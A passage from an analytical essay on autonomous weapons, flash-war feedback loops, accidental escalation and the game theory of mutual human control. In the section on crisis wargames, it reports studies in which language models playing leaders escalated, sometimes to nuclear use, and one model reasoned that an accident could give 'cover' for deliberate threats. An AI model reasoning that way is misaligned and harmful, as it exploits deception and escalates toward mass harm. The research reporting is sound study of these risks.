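Researchers disagree about how much of the crash to blame on the fund. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately, and so did not push the price down by using up waiting buy orders. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen found in 2016 that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. They also argued that E-Mini prices may have lost their usual link to those of the main fund tracking the same index. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said there was "no one culprit", and in *Crash Cart* (2010) he pointed to the bad news from Europe and the shortage of buyers as well as the sale.

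The role of high-frequency traders is also open to interpretation. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the 16 most active high-frequency accounts and found that their buying and selling was related to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three previous days. Together, the accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that such traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by completing their trades before slower participants.

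This study does not independently confirm the official account. The regulators relied partly on a preliminary version of the study, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The study's data also left out orders that never led to a trade. Still, under either account, the crash could have happened without any program malfunctioning. If the fast traders behaved as usual and the fund's program followed its instructions, the crash was an interaction failure, however one divides the blame.

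### The same loop at a border

In a hypothetical crisis, A and B each have a fleet of armed drones on their own side of a shared border, and neither government wants to fight. A's software keeps 1.2 times as many drones in the air as it detects on B's side, to give A a margin of safety if B attacks. B's software keeps 1.1 times as many as it detects on A's side. Once either system detects 100 enemy drones in the air, it treats this as a sign of imminent attack and allows its own drones to fire at any enemy drone within 500 metres. All these numbers are invented.

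A sends up 10 drones for a routine patrol. B responds with 1.1 times as many, or 11, and A then raises its number to 1.2 times B's, or about 13. Each round multiplies the number of drones on each side by 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32.

| Rounds completed | A's drones in the air | B's drones in the air |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 4 | 30 | 33 |
| 8 | 92 | 101 |
| 9 | 122 | 134 |

If each round takes 30 seconds, both fleets have permission to fire after four and a half minutes. One of B's drones then swerves in the wind and comes within 500 metres of one of A's, which shoots it down.

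After the first shot, a second loop can start in which each side's fire triggers the other's. Its growth depends on the average number of missiles each side fires per incoming missile, multiplied together. If A's drones answer every missile with two and B's answer every missile with one, the product is two, so the number of shots doubles each round, after both sides have replied, until the drones run out of missiles or targets. If both sides instead answer one for one but detect only 80% of the missiles fired at them, the product is 0.64 and the exchange fades, with the first shot leading to four more on average.

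Officers could follow the same rules and reach the same numbers, but if an officer took 20 minutes over each response, nine rounds would take six hours. Someone would have time to ask why the other side was launching so many drones, or to phone and find out. Human control helps because it slows the loop and because a person can depart from the rule, though an officer who approves every launch the software recommends provides only the delay.

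### The flash-war argument

A flash war, named after the flash crash, is a conflict that automated systems start or widen faster than people can stop it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) gives the fullest version of the argument that autonomous weapons could cause one. Altmann and Sauer both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and favour a ban on such weapons.

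The argument starts from the military value of speed. If the faster swarm of drones wins, armed forces will take people out of any decision where a delay of seconds or minutes could mean defeat. In a severe crisis, opposing swarms may wait close to each other, and their software will have a split second to react to signs of an attack. A swarm that holds its fire risks being destroyed before it can shoot. A false sign, such as a glint of sunlight that the software mistakes for a rocket flame, could then start an exchange of fire that turns the crisis into a war.

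Altmann and Sauer contrast this with the Cold War, when American and Soviet early-warning systems gave several false alarms of a nuclear attack. People checked the alarms and found the mistakes, which they had time to do because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. The record shows that this time was useful, but it may make human judgment look more reliable than it was. If people had believed one of the alarms, the result might have been a nuclear war that left few people to record the error.

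Scharre had compared autonomous weapons with trading algorithms a year earlier, in his CNAS study. He also thought that governments that normally avoid autonomous weapons might deploy them in a crisis to keep their soldiers out of danger. The weapons would then be near a rival's forces when an unwanted shot could do the most harm.

Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, adds that a government may be unable to predict when its own weapons will fire first, since they might adopt a pre-emptive strategy their commanders did not foresee. He cites the Go-playing program AlphaGo, whose games against itself struck experts as utterly foreign. AlphaGo is good evidence that a learning system can surprise experts, but weaker evidence that a weapon would surprise its owners by starting a fight, because AlphaGo's surprising moves followed the rules of Go and served the goal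 its designers had set.

No clash of this kind was known in 2020, when Leys wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*. The flash-war argument therefore relied on reasoning and comparisons with civilian software. Those comparisons show that harmful loops occur, and Altmann and Sauer add that small crashes and interventions happen in markets every day. But estimating how often interactions between algorithms cause crashes would also require counting the harmless interactions.

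Altmann and Sauer accept that the mechanism would not operate against an adversary without autonomous weapons. They may concede slightly too much, because B's officers could still form a loop with A's machines. But each round would then take at least as long as the officers needed to respond, which would give them a chance to break the loop. Interaction failures are therefore much more dangerous when both sides use autonomous weapons than when only one does. By itself, this added danger would push the rivals towards a game of chicken rather than a stag hunt.

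### Why rivals cannot test their systems together

An army that buys two systems from different suppliers can test them together and look for feedback loops before fielding them, but it cannot do this with an enemy's system. Scharre noted that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, so each side has to test its weapons against a guess about how the other's will behave.

Even a properly run test can give the wrong answer if the guess about the other side's system is wrong. In the border example, suppose A's engineers believe that B puts up 0.8 drones for each of A's. The product in their simulation is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the number of drones falls by 4% a round and the engineers approve the system. But B's true factor is 1.1, so when the two fleets meet, the product is 1.32 and the number of drones grows by 32% a round.

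Even a correct guess about B's factor may become wrong. B can change the factor with a software update, and may do so during a crisis because its commanders have become more worried. Leys expects the uncertainty to persist because rivals keep replacing their weapons, and what they learn when two old systems meet may not apply to the new ones.

Watching the rival helps less than it did on Amazon. Eisen could work out the sellers' rules because the prices were public and the rules stayed the same for days. Once he and the people he talked to understood the rules, they began thinking of ways to exploit them. A rival would do the same. If B learned that A always puts up 1.2 times as many drones as it detects, B could use cheap decoys to draw A's fleet to one end of the border and then attack at the other. Leys concludes that a perfectly predictable autonomous weapon would be vulnerable to a more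 adaptable one. Armed forces therefore have a reason to make their weapons somewhat unpredictable, even though this makes accidents harder to foresee.

Deception makes the problem worse. B may use cautious rules on ordinary patrols, when A is watching, and keep more aggressive ones for war. It may also feed A's sensors false signals. Leys imagines Hamas putting a targeting radar on the roof of a school so that an Israeli Harpy, a drone that hunts for radars, would fire the first shot. A realistic joint test would have to include tricks like this, but a side that revealed them could not count on them in a war.

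### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

An exchange has authority over every trader and can halt all trading at once. Altmann and Sauer point out that no such authority exists over rival states. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage. After the flash crash they cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., but nobody can cancel a missile strike. In these respects a flash war would be worse than a flash crash, so the differences between war and markets are not in themselves a reason to worry less.

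FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the exchange's five-second halt had worked well on 6 May, but might be too short if major news broke. Two governments trying to establish whether a clash was an accident would need far longer.

Markets also have a stabilising force that a battle may lack. Falling prices eventually attract buyers, who returned within a few seconds in 2010. Losing drones, by contrast, may make a swarm more likely to fire its remaining missiles before it loses them too. Still, the loop must end by the time the missiles run out, even if nobody intervenes.

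A sceptic could also say that weapons are slower than trades. A sale is almost complete once someone decides to make it, but in war each round of a loop includes the time that ships, aircraft or missiles take to move, which software cannot shorten. If two warships need an hour to get into position, replacing a captain who takes five minutes to decide with software that takes a second only shortens the round from 65 minutes to about 60, which would still leave people time to intervene.

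The sceptic is right about those ships, but not about every encounter. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 500 metres in ten seconds, so an operator who needs a minute to decide would be too late. Leys explains that the US Navy's Phalanx gun, a last defence against missiles that have almost reached a ship, can fire automatically because waiting for a crew member's approval might mean losing the ship. Jamming and locking a radar on to a target also take almost no time. Machine-speed loops are therefore a danger mainly where opposing weapons are already close together or where the response is electronic. This includes the swarms that Altmann and Sauer describe.

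Designers can also limit how strongly a weapon responds. If A's software never launches more than 50 drones, B's rule never requires more than 55, and neither fleet reaches the 100 that would permit firing. A can impose this limit without B's agreement or knowledge. The Amazon loop likewise ended when one seller's price dropped. Leys proposes that autonomous weapons should, in some circumstances, have to take the first hit before they shoot back. If the first shot was a mistake, such a rule could end the exchange after the loss of a few drones.

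The risk is that the first shot was part of a real attack. A's 50 drones may then face several hundred, and if they wait to be hit, few may be left to fire back. Altmann and Sauer expect armed forces to discard such checks in the pursuit of speed. They are predicting what governments will choose, and the mathematics of the loop does not force that choice. A government that fears a surprise attack more than an accident will set its limits high or do without them. It will be most tempted to do so in a crisis, when its sensors may not be able to distinguish a false alarm from the start of a real attack.

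## Whether an accidental clash would escalate

A few lost drones are cheap to replace, so whether the shared risk of accidents justifies mutual human control depends heavily on how often a small clash grows into something far worse.

Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, follows the American research institute RAND in defining escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody intended, such as a missile launch caused by faulty software. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that affects the rival in a way the actor did not foresee.

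The US Department of Defense's *Regional Net Assessment Amphibious Warfare Simulation* (2014) contains an example of inadvertent escalation. China moved its DF-31 missiles out of garrison to keep them safe. The United States took this as a show of resolve and sent its ballistic missile submarines out of port. When China later deployed submarines and did want the Americans to notice, the Americans received no intelligence about it.

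A crisis can involve both accidental and inadvertent escalation. Suppose an autonomous drone shoots down a rival's aircraft by mistake. The rival bombs the drone's base, expecting this to settle the matter, but the drone's owner takes the bombing for the start of an invasion. The shootdown was accidental escalation, and the bombing was inadvertent escalation. Johnson also warns that the categories overlap, since a government might deliberately launch nuclear weapons because of a false alarm.

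The argument requires an estimate of *q*, the chance that one unintended engagement leads to sustained fighting between the two states, well beyond the forces that first met. *q* includes only conflicts that would not have happened otherwise. A single retaliatory strike is escalation, but it counts towards *q* only if the fighting continues from there.

A clash could reach that point because the weapons widen it before either government can stop them, as in a flash war. If the weapons do not, leaders may still widen it once they learn what has happened. Let *m* be the chance that the machines do it, and *d* the chance that leaders' decisions do it when the machines have not. Then

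*q* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *d*.

Leaders who stay calm about a lost drone reduce *d* but do not change *m*, which depends on the weapons' firing rules, their numbers and how close together they are.

### What people do when they lose a machine

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study published by RAND in 2020, drew on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The study also suggests that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate.

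One game can show that players may lose control of events in this way, but not how often they would. "Inadvertent" may be the right word for what happened, because the players deliberately chose how much autonomy to give their systems, even if nobody intended what the systems did next. They made that choice partly to signal resolve.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports a more controlled test, with seven games and 28 players who had military experience. Each team of three to five acted as a US military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard were dead. Lin-Greenberg assigned the players at random and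 kept the rest of the scenario the same.

None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. They proposed protests, threats of sanctions, higher alert levels or a show of force, and some of their members joked about the loss. One team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

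Seven games is a very small sample, but the difference is probably real. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be exactly the teams that lost a crew would be 1 in 35, or about 3%. The size of the difference is much less certain. Even if 53% of teams would recommend strikes after losing a drone, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of four teams did.

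A survey of 158 US military officers supports the result. Given five options ranging from no action to a limited airstrike, the officers on average chose milder responses when the rival had shot down a drone than when it had shot down a crewed aircraft. They wanted a stronger response for a crewed aircraft even when its pilot survived, so pilot deaths were not the only reason for the difference.

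Lin-Greenberg also describes two real cases. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The cases differ in more than the presence of a pilot, but they fit the pattern. Neither incident led to war between Russia and Turkey.

The RAND game suggests that autonomy makes escalation more likely, but Lin-Greenberg's games suggest that using machines makes it less likely. Both could be right, because RAND's players saw the machines' speed widen a conflict (*m*), while Lin-Greenberg's players had time to discuss how to respond to a single loss (*d*).

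Lin-Greenberg's result also gives only limited support to autonomous weapons, because the drones he studied had remote pilots. Two rivals that keep human control can fly such drones too, and their leaders would have the same reason for restraint after losing one. The result therefore supports autonomy only where autonomous weapons replace crewed ships and aircraft that would otherwise have stayed in use.

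The restraint also depends on nobody dying. An autonomous drone that attacks a crewed warship by mistake may kill more people than the MC-12 was carrying. Even a clash that destroys only machines might provoke a harsher response if it destroys many of them. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could also provoke one. A government that loses 40 drones in ten minutes may well conclude that its rival is trying to disarm it.

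Drones may also make clashes more frequent. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a later talk by Lin-Greenberg, reports his view that leaders are more willing to start confrontations when their own people are not in danger, which leads to more conflicts, though generally less intense ones. *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, raises a similar concern that armed drones may make the use of force seem less risky than it is. In another of his wargames, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more likely to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected no retaliation.

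Some invented numbers show how these effects combine.

| Forces that meet | Clashes per decade | *m* | *d* | *q* | Expected larger conflicts per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 10 | 0 | 2% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Remotely piloted drones | 20 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| Autonomous drones | 20 | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

Leaders are equally restrained after losing either kind of drone (the bottom two rows), and much more restrained than after losing crewed aircraft. Autonomous drones still produce three times as many larger conflicts as remotely piloted ones, because there is a 1% chance (*m*) that the machines widen the clash themselves. If *m* were zero, the two rows would be identical, and the excess accident cost would have to come from additional clashes or additional deaths in them.

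### When the weapon kills by mistake

Another wargame with human players involved an accident closer to the kind at issue. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams, which played advisers to the US president. In the scenario, a US carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules for using a new autonomous weapon. Whatever they recommended, the president then used the weapon, which misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia.

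Lamparth and colleagues told every team of experts that the weapon had not performed as intended. They varied how accurate it was, how well its crew had trained, and whether China then tried to escalate or to preserve the status quo. China's behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the teams' decisions, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not.

This makes the injured side's reaction especially important, but the game did not test it. The players advised the government whose weapon had misfired and knew the deaths were an accident. Leaders in Beijing would have had only an American explanation, which they might not have believed. Every team also experienced the misfire, so the game cannot show how much an accident adds to escalation.

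A government may want to believe that an attack on it was an accident, because this gives it a reason not to retaliate. But if rivals learn that claiming a malfunction prevents retaliation, one of them may attack on purpose and blame the software. Autonomy makes that excuse more plausible, which makes honest explanations harder to trust.

### Language models in the role of leaders

Researchers have also run crisis games in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, play the leaders. These games are easy to repeat, but they test the models as political decision-makers, not weapons meeting in the field. A drone's targeting software may classify objects and apply firing rules without considering what an enemy government wants. The results bear on *q* only if governments give such models a say in decisions about war, or if the models react to accidents much as human leaders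 would.

Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with people by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same wargame. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first part of the game, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the new weapon for automated targeting. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious defect in a model of how leaders decide.

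The best-known early finding of escalation comes from models that are now several generations old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of one model each governed a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers sorted the actions by severity and calculated an escalation score.

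They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that escalatory actions were still less common than peaceful ones. They also report that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, and that better reasoning did not prevent it.

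*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is more relevant to accidents because its game included them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions among the options.

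With a small probability, the game replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one. Only that model was told, so its rival saw the action with no indication of whether it was deliberate. At least one such accident occurred in 86% of the games. Two games ended in all-out nuclear war because of an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule raised both choices to the maximum. Payne describes these wars as GPT-5.2's own choices in some footnotes, but he attributes both to the rule in his results section. Gemini chose the only all-out war that was deliberate.

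Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and two of those games ended in all-out war because of an accident. This is not a sound estimate of *q*, because Payne's accidents changed the decision of a head of state, and the two that led to all-out war came when GPT-5.2 had already chosen to threaten or wage nuclear war. A clash between two drone patrols would start near the bottom of the scale. The wars do illustrate that an error of the same size is much more dangerous late in a crisis, when one more step may bring all-out war.

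The models' reactions to their own accidents are also worrying. When Claude's rival did not know that an escalation had been accidental, Claude reasoned that the accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear threats. A human government might see the same opportunity, so its rival would have good reason to distrust any later claim that a weapon had malfunctioned.

League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows why the models escalate so readily. They ran their own crisis game, in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The cause might be the models' training, the instructions they receive or the design of the game. Payne's results suggest that the design matters a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. But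 each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate its effect from the rest of the scenario's. Rivera and colleagues also caution that their prompts probably affected the results. High escalation rates in these games are therefore weak evidence of how human leaders would act, and no evidence of how far weapons would widen a clash on their own.

### The drone of 2019 and the false alarm of 1983

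On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft worth about $130 million. Iran said the aircraft had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. The shootdown was deliberate, but President Donald Trump said that day that he suspected somebody had made a mistake. His response shows what a leader may do when he thinks an attack might have been an error and only a machine is lost.

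Trump said the United States was ready that night to strike three Iranian sites. When he asked how many people would die, a general told him 150. He said he called off the strike ten minutes before it was due because it was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. Lin-Greenberg notes that the United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with keeping the incident from starting a broader war. Trump similarly said that a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference." His public explanation is imperfect evidence of his reasons, and he may have had others for avoiding a war with Iran. The decision was also close, and another president, or Trump on another night, might have let the strike go ahead.

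During the false alarm of 1983, a much more junior person had the chance to prevent escalation. On 26 September, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as the flames of rising missiles.

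Petrov later told David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* that he had doubted anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches either. A computer that required radar confirmation would also have held back, but Petrov's doubt about the five missiles drew on an understanding of what an American attack would be for, which the satellites could not supply. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors would still have had to believe the alarm and decide to act on it, so it is uncertain how close the Soviet Union came to launching.

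Petrov used the pause to work out whether an attack was real, while Trump knew the attack was real and used the pause to decide whether the next step was worth the consequences.

If governments automate their weapons but leaders still decide whether to go to war, leaders would keep most of their ability to pause as Trump did. The Iranians had already fired and the Global Hawk was unarmed, so a more autonomous version of it would have left Trump with the same decision. If the aircraft had instead carried missiles, and software that fired back at any radar guiding a missile towards it, it might have killed the crew of the Iranian battery within a minute. Trump could still have refused to order further strikes, but the soldiers' deaths would have given Iran's leaders a reason to retaliate.

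People in nuclear warning centres could still question an alarm before anyone acted on it, as Petrov did, provided that governments kept them there, but nobody could question an autonomous drone's sensor reading before it acted. By the time a person heard of the suspected attack, the drone might already have responded, and the evidence of an attack would then include real wreckage. Leaders would still formally decide between war and peace, but they would do so later and in a worse situation.

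The Cuban missile crisis shows that leaders can still hold back at that stage. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. President John F. Kennedy did not retaliate at once. But according to minutes that Lin-Greenberg cites, he told his advisers that the United States should bomb the missile sites in Cuba if they fired on more aircraft. Kennedy could wait because the Soviet officers did not shoot down another plane. Automatic batteries that fired at every American aircraft in range might have fired on the next flight and met his condition for bombing.

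### What a record without war can show

States have survived many dangerous incidents. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people, and the United States responded with a large military mobilisation but did not go to war. If such incidents almost never cause wars, that is better evidence of a tiny *q* for forces under human control than for autonomous ones.

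If a list of 300 independent incidents between rivals included none that led to a much larger conflict, the rule of thumb used earlier for error rates, 3/*n*, would put the chance of such escalation below about 1% per incident, with 95% confidence. Nobody has an agreed list of this kind, and compiling one fairly would be difficult. Historians tend to treat an incident that leads to war as part of that war, and a list of incidents "without war" excludes such cases by definition.

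One such failure began on the night of 7 July 1937, when Japanese troops on exercise near the Marco Polo Bridge outside Beijing heard shots and found that one of their soldiers was missing. He soon turned up unharmed, and historians still disagree about who fired. Local commanders agreed on a ceasefire within days, but both governments sent reinforcements, and by August China and Japan were fighting a full-scale war. The case shows that weeks of human deliberation can fail to contain a minor clash, although Japan might have attacked China before long anyway, so the shots may not have caused the war.

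Even a complete list would mostly be evidence about *d*, the chance that leaders widen a clash. In nearly all the incidents, people controlled the weapons on both sides, and the machines had little or no chance to widen the fighting by themselves. So the 300 incidents would put no limit on *m* for two autonomous fleets, just as a long record of safe driving by people is no guide to how often a new self-driving car will crash.

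Only encounters between autonomous weapons could provide that limit directly. If 30 accidental clashes occurred and none escalated, the 3/*n* rule would put *q* below 10%. Getting below 1% would take about 300 clashes with no escalation. A government would therefore have to go through many accidents, including some in serious crises, to learn whether they were tolerable, and software updates could make the count obsolete before it was finished.

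*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists accidents, speed and the loss of human "firebreaks" among the ways AI might destabilise relations between rivals, but stresses that any forecast this early is very uncertain. It also suggests that the danger may change as people gain experience and become less prone to automation bias. Experience could therefore lower *q* over time, although people would have little of it during the first few clashes.

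The evidence is consistent with a wide range of values for *q*, the chance of escalation. When a clash destroys a few machines, kills nobody and ends by itself outside a crisis, the officers' reluctance to fight over a drone and the restraint of 2015 and 2019 make a chance well below 1% plausible. When armed swarms are close together in a severe crisis and may kill people before leaders can intervene, neither the games nor the historical record rules out 10% or more. It is therefore reasonable to try values from one in 1,000 to one in ten, though this range is a judgement rather than a measurement. The expected loss from the same clash is 100 times greater at the top of the range than at the bottom.

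## How large the shared cost must be

The accident cost needed to keep a government from deploying autonomous weapons depends on who bears the cost of each kind of accident and whether the accident could happen when only one side's weapons are autonomous.

### Who pays for an accident

Defense One (2015) noted that the worst results of autonomous weapon failures may include fratricide, civilian deaths and unintended escalation in a crisis. Fratricide harms only the weapon's owner and may benefit its rival.

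A clash between rivals harms both of them, but rarely equally. Suppose A's autonomous drone attacks B's crewed frigate by mistake. A loses a drone and a few missiles, while B may lose a ship and a hundred sailors. If A considers only its direct losses, it has little selfish reason to prevent the accident. It has a strong reason only if B might retaliate or the fighting might spread, so the claim that both sides suffer depends largely on whether some clashes escalate.

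A wider war would harm both sides and countries that had no say in it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race for a dangerous military technology in which a disaster affects all states. Two self-interested rivals would ignore the harm to outsiders, so both could accept a risk that was far too large for everyone else.

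A loss to a country is also not always a loss to its leaders. Sterbenz and Trager argue in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* that autonomous weapons let leaders fight with little risk to their soldiers' lives, so fighting does those leaders much less political harm. If a government cares little about losing a ship, the accident cost in its calculation is small, however many people were aboard.

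A government may even count its rival's loss as a gain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security in an AI race as its own capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". The same idea works for accidents. If *k* is the weight that A gives to B's losses, then

cost as A sees it = A's loss − (*k* × B's loss).

If each side loses 3 and *k* is one half, A counts the accident as a loss of only 1.5. If *k* is one, A counts it as no loss, so an accident that hurts both sides equally cannot deter A, however large the losses are.

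Few governments would go that far about a major war. A war that ruined both A and B would strengthen every other power relative to both, so a government that cares about its rank in the world would still lose. But even a less extreme rivalry can make a shared danger less of a deterrent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which a state that has fallen behind avoids a risky technology if the rivalry is only moderate. If the rivalry is intense and the state is not too far behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage.

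### Subtracting accidents from the payoffs

As before, T is a side's payoff from being the only autonomous side, R from mutual human control, P from mutual autonomy and S from being the only restrained side, all before accidents. Three more letters stand for the excess accident cost, measured against human control on both sides:

- ***a*** is the cost to a side that is the only one to deploy autonomy.
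- ***h*** is the cost to its human-controlled rival in the same situation.
- ***b*** is the cost to each side when both deploy.

Subtracting these costs gives a new table, again with A's payoff first.

| | B keeps human control | B deploys autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | R, R | S − *h*, T − *a* |
| **A deploys autonomy** | T − *a*, S − *h* | P − *b*, P − *b* |

If B keeps human control, A gets R by doing the same and T − *a* by deploying. A therefore does best to keep human control if

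*a* > T − R.

The right-hand side, *g*, is the gain from being the only autonomous side. The harm A would suffer from accidents if it deployed alone must exceed this gain.

If B deploys, A gets P − *b* by deploying too and S − *h* by holding back. A does best to deploy if

*b* − *h* < P − S.

The right-hand side, *x*, is the military loss from being the only restrained side. The left-hand side is the accident cost that A could avoid by holding back after B has deployed. If that avoidable cost is smaller than *x*, A deploys.

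When *a* is greater than *g* and *b* − *h* is less than *x*, each side does best to copy the other. If both sides also prefer mutual human control to mutual autonomy, the game is a stag hunt. Both sides already have this preference in a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments that began by preferring mutual autonomy would come to prefer mutual human control only if *b* also exceeded P − R.

That extra requirement often makes no difference. If T is greater than P, any *a* that exceeds T − R also exceeds P − R, so any *b* at least as large as *a* meets the requirement. But *b* could be smaller than *a*. Judging by Lin-Greenberg's wargames, an autonomous fleet might provoke more dangerous retaliation when it meets crewed ships than when it meets other machines.

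Assuming that both sides prefer mutual human control once they have counted accidents, and that autonomy does not reduce accidents, there are four possibilities.

| | *b* − *h* is less than *x* | *b* − *h* is greater than *x* |
|---|---|---|
| ***a* is less than *g*** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| ***a* is greater than *g*** | Stag hunt | Human control is best whatever the rival does |

### Four worked cases

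As an invented example, let T, R, P and S be 5, 3, 2 and 0. Without accidents this is a prisoner's dilemma, and *g* and *x* are both 2.

When all three costs are small, with *a*, *h* and *b* each equal to 1, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B keeps human control | B deploys autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **A deploys autonomy** | 4, −1 | 1, 1 |

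If B keeps human control, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If B deploys, A gets 1 by deploying and −1 by holding back. Both sides therefore still deploy, and each ends with 1 instead of the 2 it would have had without accidents.

If accidents happen only when both sides are autonomous, so that *a* and *h* are 0 and *b* is 3, the result is a game of chicken.

| | B keeps human control | B deploys autonomy |
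|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A deploys autonomy** | 5, 0 | −1, −1 |

A still prefers to deploy if B holds back, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If B deploys, A would rather hold back and get 0 than deploy and get −1.

If *a*, *h* and *b* are each 3, both sides bear the same accident cost whether one deploys or both do, and the game is a stag hunt.

| | B keeps human control | B deploys autonomy |
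|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A deploys autonomy** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B keeps human control, A now does best to keep it too, because it gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get by deploying. But if B deploys, A gets −1 by deploying and −3 by keeping human control, so it deploys.

Finally, let *a* be 3, *h* be 1 and *b* be 5. A side that deploys alone loses more than it gains, a restrained side avoids most of the damage, and two autonomous fleets do each other great harm.

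| | B keeps human control | B deploys autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A deploys autonomy** | 2, −1 | −3, −3 |

If B keeps human control, A gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by deploying autonomous weapons. If B deploys them, A gets −1 by keeping human control and −3 by deploying too. Keeping human control is the better choice whatever the other side does, so neither side needs to trust the other.

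The stag hunt and this last case suggest that sharing the cost is less helpful than the argument's name implies. Suppose the restrained side in the stag hunt suffers no loss, so that *a* and *b* are 3 and *h* is 0. A side that holds back while its rival deploys now gets 0, which is better than the −1 it would get by deploying, so human control is best whatever the rival does. A cost that falls only on the owners of autonomous weapons therefore does more for restraint than the same cost spread over everyone. The argument needs the deploying side to be unable to escape the damage. In practice the damage is often shared, because much of the deploying side's loss would come from a rival that it had hurt.

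Rivalry can undo the stag hunt. If each side subtracts half of the other's accident loss from its own, costs of 3 shrink to 1.5, which is less than the gain of 2, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. When the accident costs both sides equally, *a* must be greater than

*g* ÷ (1 − *k*).

With a *g* of 2, this is 4 if *k* is one half and 20 if *k* is 0.9.

Accidents may also hurt one rival more than the other. Suppose they lower A's payoff by 3 in every case but B's by only 1, because any war would take place on A's territory. B then faces a prisoner's dilemma, so it deploys whatever A does. A would have kept human control if B had, but it expects B to deploy and so deploys too. A ends with −1 and B with 1, instead of 3 each. Mutual human control therefore requires *a* to be large enough for each government, not just on average.

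### Accidents that need two autonomous fleets

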